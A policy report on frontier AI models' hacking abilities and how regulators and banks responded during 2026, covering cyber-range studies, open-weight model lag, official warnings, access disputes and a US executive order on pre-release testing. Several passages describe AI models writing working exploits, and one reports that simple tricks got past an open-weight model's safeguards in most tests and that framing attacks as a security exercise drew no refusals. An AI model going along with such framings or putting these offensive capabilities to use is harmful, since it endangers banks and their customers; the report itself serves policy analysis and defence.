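The hacking ability of Google's models is harder to judge. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released publicly on 13 October, scored 166 on Epoch's index of general ability, three points behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That index covers many skills besides hacking, so the score is only a rough guide to Argon's ability to hack a bank.

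### Could these models break into a well-defended bank?

Sceptics can point first to the missing defenders. A large bank has staff who watch its network day and night, and an intruder who sets off alarms may lose access long before step 32. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a study from April 2026, gives some idea of how much defenders matter. It tested AI attackers on several simulated networks, some with 20 or 30 machines. Without defenders, the attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time. When AI agents defended the networks, the range fell to between 0 and 55 percent. Monitoring made the most difference, and every successful move from one machine to another used login credentials.

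That partly supports the sceptics. But in some scenarios the attackers still won about half the time, and the strongest attacker in the study was Opus 4.6, which is much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The defenders were AI models too, so the result is weak evidence of how a bank's human security team would do. The networks were also far smaller than a major bank's. A larger network would be harder for an intruder to navigate, but would offer more places to hide.

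Another objection is that Anthropic chose its own examples. Some of the flaws it presented are less alarming than they sound. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, which matters a great deal to banks, but it could not produce a working exploit.

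Outside evidence on the models' ability to find security flaws is mixed. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in its Firefox browser after scanning it with Opus 4.6 and then found 271 with Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. But in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

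Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and thought both sides were partly right. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much money. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcased flaws, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it among thousands of files. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

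Some sceptics also noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and was released without catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that many of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on newer and harder tests.

Work on real software provides better evidence against the sceptics' view. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had studied 21 patches for the core of Windows, without access to the source code, and built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also do some of this with their safeguards switched off. Even a bank with excellent monitoring is exposed to this kind of attack until it installs the patch.

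Researchers at Epoch AI then tried something similar with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and the researchers gave the model up to 48 hours to turn those fixes into a working attack. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could read a user's files and steal saved passwords just by getting the user to open a web page. On the most recent versions, the attack also needed a second, previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

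The same experiment also offers some support for the sceptics. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, so a first attempt would cost a criminal much more than $1,000. They spent about the same amount on Chrome without success. An attacker who hacked the browser on one employee's computer would also still have much more to do to reach a bank's payment system.

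The evidence shows that late patches are a greater danger to a large, closely watched bank than an AI model that carries out an entire attack on its own. Such a model is more dangerous to smaller banks and suppliers, because their networks are more like the ones AISI tested.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting the best closed models gives banks time to prepare, but only until open-weight models catch up, because no developer can cut off an open-weight model's users. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models were already close enough to make the debate over Mythos pointless.

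Government testers saw a larger gap between open-weight and closed models. CAISI, the US testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight hacking model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

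Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same tricks failed against Anthropic's protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in the comparison, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise.

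Epoch AI's estimate of the lag came out on 16 October. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, took the open-weight model with the highest Cyber ECI score, GLM-5.3, and looked for the time when the best closed models had scored about the same. Mantell and Stewart give the scores:

| Model | Developer | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 157 |
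| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Z.ai | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026, to selected organisations | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | By October 2026 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it was roughly level with the best closed models of March and April. Counting back from October, that is a lag of six to seven months. AISI instead measured the lag from the closed model's release to the open-weight model's release. By that method, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when it came out in August, well within AISI's range. The two estimates therefore do not show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October.

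Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. The index combined about fifteen benchmarks when Epoch AI introduced it in June, and most of them measured how well a model builds exploits. It is a much weaker measure of how well a model finds new flaws or avoids a bank's security staff. The lag can shrink suddenly when a new model comes out. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, to be released in early November, and early test results suggested that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

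Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview had now reached attackers, but GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. A bank that started preparing on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview had about four months before anyone could download a model nearly as good, and at least six months before anyone could download one as good.

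## Government warnings to banks in April and May 2026

### The meeting at the Treasury on 7 April

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest US banks to Treasury headquarters in Washington. Most public information about the meeting comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) named five of the chief executives, though the list may be incomplete: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend.

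Bessent and Powell arranged the meeting at short notice, when many of the executives were already in town for a gathering of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders. According to Bloomberg's sources, they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Nobody has published an account of what they said, and neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported any order or deadline.

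The Trump administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's attendance as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to that dispute.

The story came out two days later. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, then confirmed on Fox News that Bessent, with Powell, brought the bankers to the Treasury and "went through the cyber risks", according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the Treasury did not reply. Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out", whereas Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. The government's role in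 the restriction became important when foreign banks asked for access.

### Industry advice and a public roundtable

The first detailed public advice for American banks came from their own industry. On 19 April, FS-ISAC published nine recommendations in *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). It advised banks to start with the flaws they already know about, patching internet-facing systems before internal ones. It also advised them to stop granting long-standing exceptions where a patch exists, and to put repairs ahead of product launches and non-critical upgrades.

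FS-ISAC also wants banks to assume that attackers are exploiting every flaw or soon will be. Banks usually rank flaws by severity and leave those that look hard to exploit until later. That made sense when attackers had limited expert time and had to choose where to use it, but FS-ISAC argues that AI removes this limit and makes low-priority flaws usable too. It also recommends that banks run software no more than two major versions behind the latest, isolate compromised systems automatically, and report to the board how quickly they repair flaws.

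Some of this advice is hard to follow. FS-ISAC recommends a "controlled delay" before adopting new open-source software, so that others have time to find problems in it. But a new release may contain an urgent security fix, and FS-ISAC does not explain how a bank should choose between waiting and updating. The advisory also recommends keeping a real-time inventory of all systems, which a small bank would struggle to do.

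On 27 April the Treasury held a roundtable with banks, insurers, asset managers, technology firms and regulators, the third in a series on AI in finance. *AI Innovation Series* (2026), the Treasury's published summary, does not mention Mythos or the meeting of 7 April. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke about balancing the risks and benefits of AI. Participants asked for more consistent incident-reporting rules, including under the unfinished CIRCIA rule, and for "non-punitive approaches" that would encourage firms to report promptly. Several complained that suppliers may adopt AI tools without telling them. The Treasury said the discussion would inform later policy recommendations, but the summary gave banks little guidance on what the government wanted them to do.

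### Should private warnings leave a record?

In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Cornell Law School master's student Ovais Rehman Shah objects that the 7 April meeting produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement". Officials may have kept private notes, and Hassett confirmed the meeting, but the government has not published an account of the warning.

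Shah worries about what would happen if a bank that attended suffered a serious breach later. Shareholders might sue the directors for ignoring a red flag, or investors might claim that the bank failed to disclose a risk its chief executive had heard about from Bessent and Powell. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might call the bank's security unreasonable in light of the warning. With no official record, all of them would have to argue about what the two officials had said.

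The risk from shareholder suits is probably modest. Delaware courts, which would hear most of them, make such suits hard to win. In 2022 one court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose hacked updates had exposed thousands of customers. The FTC argument is even weaker because federal law exempts banks from the commission's powers over unfair practices, though a private plaintiff might use the commission's reasoning.

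Shah proposes that the Treasury and the bank regulators, working with CISA, issue joint guidance on such meetings. The agencies would state in advance what justifies a meeting: a credible finding that a model is far better at hacking than earlier tools, evidence that it works on software banks use, and a judgement that normal supervisory channels are inadequate. Chief executives of the most important banks would have to attend in person, along with leaders of major energy and healthcare organisations. The agencies would then send attendees a confidential written summary, and each firm would pass it to its board's risk committee and document its response.

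This procedure would have improved the 7 April warning by giving boards the same text and by including hospitals and power companies. But the meeting might not have met Shah's own conditions. Anthropic's results were evidence of a large advance in hacking, yet regulators already had examiners assigned to these banks and could have written to every bank in the country. A strict attendance rule might also have delayed the meeting, which was possible at short notice largely because the executives were in town.

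The proposal would help uninvited banks least. Shah's minimum list leaves out regional and community banks, and the summary would count as confidential supervisory information, which federal rules generally bar banks from sharing with each other. The guidance also could not require anything, because the bank regulators' 2021 rule says supervisory guidance does not have the force of law.

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. A public list of banks' weaknesses would help attackers, and news of an emergency meeting could alarm depositors. Shah acknowledges that agencies may also avoid written records because courts can order their release and they limit what supervisors can do later. In Britain, Bailey told Parliament that the Bank of England could not disclose how prepared individual firms were, and gave only an overall assessment. But these reasons do not explain why agencies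 could not send every bank a general warning in writing.

On 29 April, Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, emailed technology, security and risk chiefs at banks and insurers across the country. The email named Mythos and said such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", according to *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters later obtained a partly redacted copy through an access-to-information request. The email came three weeks after the American meeting, but it reached many more firms and left a record that could be released without revealing sensitive details.

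### Who could test their systems with the model

A warning about AI hacking is more useful to a bank that can use a similar model to look for flaws in its own systems. Bank of America, like JPMorgan, had been a member of Project Glasswing from the start, a source told Reuters for *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). By mid-May, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley also had access to Mythos, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). At least four of the five banks known to have been at the Treasury on 7 April could therefore test their own systems with the model five weeks later.

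Reuters' sources said the model was finding hundreds to thousands of low- to moderate-severity flaws. It was especially good at combining several minor flaws into a serious attack, which supports FS-ISAC's advice not to leave low-ranked flaws for later. Banks were taking days to patch some flaws that they might previously have left for weeks, and they might have to take systems offline more often to do so.

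One of the sources said smaller American banks could not afford the model and lacked the computing power to use it, though large banks were sharing some of their findings. The community banks' association, ICBA, had begun working with Glasswing members in April to make sure small banks' concerns were heard (ICBA, 2026). Dortch (2026) explained in the association's *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* that community banks do not have the developers and software teams that large banks have. A small bank that rents its main systems from a supplier usually cannot inspect or repair the code, so giving the supplier access to the model would help the bank more than giving the bank access.

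Foreign banks had the staff to use the model but could not get it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic's regional head, Pip White, said on 16 April that British financial institutions would have it within a week. In late May they still did not have it. *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*, from iTnews, reported Bailey as saying that Anthropic was willing to share it, but access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration".

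OpenAI then offered an alternative to Mythos. FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool* reported that nine large British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, had received its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Mythos remained unavailable to most British banks after the US restricted its export in June. White House officials signalled "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to Koopman (2026) in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Harriet Rees, the government's AI adviser for banking, told Seers for *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that by mid-July only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, mostly the local operations of American lenders.

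In Germany, Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel argued on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). A week later, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the European Commission and European governments to officially request access from Anthropic, "or rather the United States". Theurer told Canepa (2026), in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, that banks could not test which flaws the model would find unless they used it.

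On 19 May European banks still had no access to Mythos, although Anthropic was expected to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities that Bailey chairs (Payment Expert, *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*, 2026). The June export order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA did not get access to the newer Mythos 5 until September, three months after selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

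Japan had more success by going through the US Treasury. On 12 May, officials from the country's three largest banks met Bessent during his visit to Tokyo, and the American side said it would "positively consider" giving them access, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Three weeks later, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions had been accepted. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she thanked Bessent for keeping his promise, called Anthropic "a private company, at least in principle", and said the start date for testing was a separate matter.

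The contrast between Britain and Japan suggests that the US government's approval mattered more than Anthropic's willingness to give access, even before the June export order. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview in April, so close security ties with Washington evidently did not guarantee access for banks. The institute was not guaranteed access either. In September, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

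It is harder to say how much the delay harmed foreign banks. GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, so British banks that received OpenAI's version were not defenceless, and every bank benefits when Glasswing members get a flaw in shared software fixed. But neither helps much if a bank has flaws in its own code and no model good enough to find them. Bailey accepted that some restriction was "an important component of managing the risks", but called for more international cooperation.

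### The British joint statement of 15 May

Britain's warning, published by the FCA, covered every regulated financial firm. The FCA, the Bank of England and HM Treasury said that frontier models could already do more than a skilled hacker, faster and at lower cost. They warned that firms that had underinvested in basic security would become "progressively more exposed", and set out what firms should do in five areas.

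| Area | What firms should do | What the authorities leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Ensure that the board understands the risk, take unsupported old systems into account in spending decisions, and consider insurance | How much to spend and when to replace old systems |
| Vulnerabilities | Rank and repair flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate, while limiting the risk of faulty repairs | How many days a repair may take |
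| Suppliers | Keep track of outside applications, code libraries and services, including open-source software, and be ready to fix large numbers of flaws that others find | What to do if a supplier has no patch |
| Protection | Secure accounts, networks and data so that a model has less to attack, and consider AI-enabled defences | Whether a particular firm needs AI defences |
| Response and recovery | Respond to disruption and recover quickly, drawing on practices the authorities published in October 2025 | Any new limit on how long recovery may take |

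A footnote says that the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations", so a supervisor can still penalise a bank only for breaking an existing rule. But many of those rules require "effective" or "adequate" systems, and what counts as adequate depends on the threat. The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that firms should expect supervisors to judge their controls against a more demanding environment. *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* (Hopkins, 2026) similarly describes the statement as a recalibration of how firms approach cyber risk.

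Bailey made the change more explicit in July, when he wrote that frontier AI "raises the bar" for the "severe but plausible" scenarios in which British banks must stay within their impact tolerances. Suppose a bank had tested whether it could restore payments after one supplier failed. If attackers can now plausibly hit two suppliers in the same week, the bank may no longer meet the rule, even though neither the rule nor its systems have changed.

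The authorities relied on existing rules, so they could act within six weeks of the Mythos announcement without a long consultation, but this left firms unsure what was expected of them. Baker McKenzie could not tell whether the advice on AI-enabled defences was for all firms or only for those using frontier AI, and recommended that each firm record why it does or does not use such defences. A bank also cannot know whether repairing a serious flaw in ten days is fast enough until its supervisor gives a view.

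More formal requirements may follow. Bailey said that a forthcoming consultation on cyber risk would cover frontier AI, and that the Bank was considering whether to expect stronger recovery options for systems critical to financial stability. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reconstructs a system from scratch on clean machines in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main system is down.

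American bank regulators had set no formal expectations of this kind by the end of May, although the ECB had begun to press euro-area banks (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*).

### The NCSC's advice on a "patch wave"

The British authorities referred firms to the NCSC for technical detail. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (Bank of England, 2026) lists NCSC guidance on preparing for frontier AI, on using AI models to find flaws, and on a coming "patch wave".

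Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had given the patch-wave warning on 1 May. He expected AI to expose decades of badly written or outdated code within a short time, forcing organisations to install many updates quickly, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. The advice is for all organisations, including banks, hospitals, utilities and government departments, but the NCSC cannot compel them to follow it.

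Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* describes advice that organisations first find and fix all the systems they expose to the internet, then their cloud services, and then the machines on their own premises. They should turn on suppliers' automatic updates where these are secure and do not interrupt service. They should rank other updates by risk, bringing forward fixes for any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Old systems that no longer receive patches should be replaced or brought back under a supplier's support.

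The same day, the NCSC reissued updated guidance on managing vulnerabilities, which begins with the principle "update by default", according to SQ Magazine. This principle is easier to apply to an office laptop than to a payment system, where a faulty update could stop thousands of transfers. The NCSC accepts that organisations will have to balance security against disruption, and the joint statement asks banks to limit the risks of faster patching. Neither specifies how much testing a bank may skip when an exploit could appear within a day.

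## The US executive order of June 2026 and the NSA's role in testing models

While the warnings of April and May dealt with banks' defences, the US government was also deciding how to test the capabilities of new AI models before their release. In early May a civilian testing centre led this work under voluntary agreements. A month later President Trump made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models needed special handling.

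### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from its parent agency, NIST. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

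Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A test of the ordinary version reflects both the model's hacking skill and its tendency to refuse. Officials need to measure the skill separately because attackers may get around the refusals. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part through a working group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA could therefore have contributed its knowledge to CAISI's tests.

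Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. But the day before the announcement, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. Defense One (2026) described a debate over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee evaluations.

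### How mandatory review became voluntary

The administration considered mandatory reviews and then dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. An earlier outline of the executive order would have given the government 90 days to assess a powerful model before release. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

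David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's "AI czar" in March, played a key role in the delay, according to media reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). He dropped his opposition once the 90 days were cut to 30. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes him calling the change "a game changer" because AI companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases".

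Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, in private on 2 June. It also narrowed the Commerce Department's role. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* notes that the secretary was now to help with the testing process "through" the director of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, a condition missing from the earlier draft. Ten days later, the department's export-control bureau restricted two Anthropic models using separate powers that the new wording did not limit.

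Trump's order asks for more than Biden's 2023 reporting requirement, since developers would hand over the model itself, but compliance is voluntary. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order could not lawfully have made it mandatory. A compulsory permit would have needed an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and the order invokes no statute for its review process.

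### One model's path through section 3

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the review process in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. To see how the process should work, suppose a developer wants to give a new model to selected banks and software companies on 1 November and to the public on 1 December.

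The developer first asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". To answer, officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The order requires them to share the assessment with the developer only "as appropriate".

Officials then compare the model's performance with a classified threshold. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA, and officials from the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War). The order is ambiguous about what the director determines, because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or finding that a particular model has passed it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean that the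 director decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has passed it.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. In the example, that means from 2 October at the earliest. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, and protecting and using the company's intellectual property. The order leaves the details of these requirements to the voluntary framework.

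The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so banks are obvious candidates. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, so a bank cannot qualify by meeting a published standard. A separate part of the order directs CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

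Just Security points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it, and does not specify whether the government loses access after 30 days. If the government kept access in the example, it would have the model for 60 days before the public did.

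Thirty days is also short compared with the 43 days that the median organisation took to patch a flaw in 2025. Suppose testers used the model to find a dangerous flaw in banking software on 2 October, and the supplier published a patch the same day. A bank working at the median pace would finish installing it on 14 November, 13 days after the partners received the model and 17 days before the public did. The time between partner access and public release may therefore matter more to most banks than the government's 30 days, but the order sets no minimum for the time between partner access and release.

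Each of these steps requires the developer's agreement. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote of designation in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." This applies more to released models, which the NSA can test as any customer can, than to unreleased ones, which it normally needs the developer's help to test. The order attaches no duty to the label, but a developer could lose business if customers or other agencies treated a covered model as dangerous. The developer could not inspect the test or use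 the order to challenge the result, because section 5 creates no right that a court can enforce.

The order does not define when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The article proposes a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its reasons. The Brennan Center thinks the order's voluntary design lets a developer release a model over the government's objections, but doubts that companies would feel free to do so, citing the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute.

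### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

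The White House briefed companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies among those present. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google and cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that attendees could not scan or photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory a month later.

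What outsiders know of the contents therefore comes mostly from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gave the fullest account:

| Subject | What sources reported | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | What counts as state of the art or as a national security risk |
| Open-weight models | Excluded, with no restriction on them once released | Whether a developer could still submit one |
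| Timing | Up to 30 days, with models as close to release as possible | What happens if the review finds a serious problem late |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who settles a disagreement among them |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Trusted partners | Some organisations get early access | Which ones, and whether foreign governments qualify |

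Nolan takes the limit on employees to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to their model while the government examines it. That would burden developers, because they use unreleased models in their own work. But the order already called for protection against insider risk when the government holds a model, so the limit may apply only to government employees.

The definition of a covered model is especially loose. In September, one of Axios's sources described it as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A company such as OpenAI can probably guess that its next leading model qualifies, but a smaller developer whose model is unusually good at hacking and average at everything else can be less sure, because the order measures hacking ability while the reported framework also refers to state-of-the-art capabilities.

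Testing nearly finished models can reveal abilities that a test of an early version might miss because later training adds them. But if officials first see a model a few weeks before release, the developer has little time to correct a serious fault and may have to delay the release. Sacks's claim that 30 days causes no delay is true only if the review overlaps with work the company would have done anyway.

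### Open-weight models and smaller developers

The framework excludes open-weight models, which attackers can run without any company watching them. Supporters of the exclusion can argue that a voluntary American review would have little effect on the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. Another source in the article says the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that".

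This reasoning does not apply to American open-weight developers, who could submit a model before releasing its weights. Review before release would arguably be more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models or what submission would involve.

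Smaller developers' complaints involve two opposing effects of exclusion from the framework. Exclusion spares them work that could slow them down while they try to catch up, but they could also lose customers if a bank's security department prefers a closed model it regards as "government-approved". Both effects could occur at once, and both are hard to measure while the rules remain private. The clearest disadvantage is that smaller developers have less information. Large developers commented on the draft and know roughly what officials want, while Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

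A coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework, Stan reports. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents. Both groups need to see the text to judge whether the framework does too much or too little.

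The White House had not published its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models covered and sharing with foreign governments among the unanswered points. No published version had appeared by early December.

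### Which models the government has reviewed

No developer or official has publicly named a model reviewed under the August framework. The known reviews came earlier and followed no published procedure. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's release on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, as Forlini reports.

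The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, discussed the testing programme in late August but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He said the agency wanted access to "all the models", far more than the leading closed models the framework reportedly covers. Bennet (2026), in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*, connects the remark with the agency's wish to acquire the best AI technology faster, so Kosiba may have been thinking of the NSA's own use of models as much as safety reviews.

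On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them.

If the report is right, developers are cooperating more than the word "voluntary" implies. But section 3 gives the NSA no power to reject models, so a "rejected" model may be one whose developer agreed to a request to wait, or one that officials stopped under another law. The total may also include the models involved in public disputes in June. Without names or dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests found dangers that the developers had missed.

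### The case for the NSA

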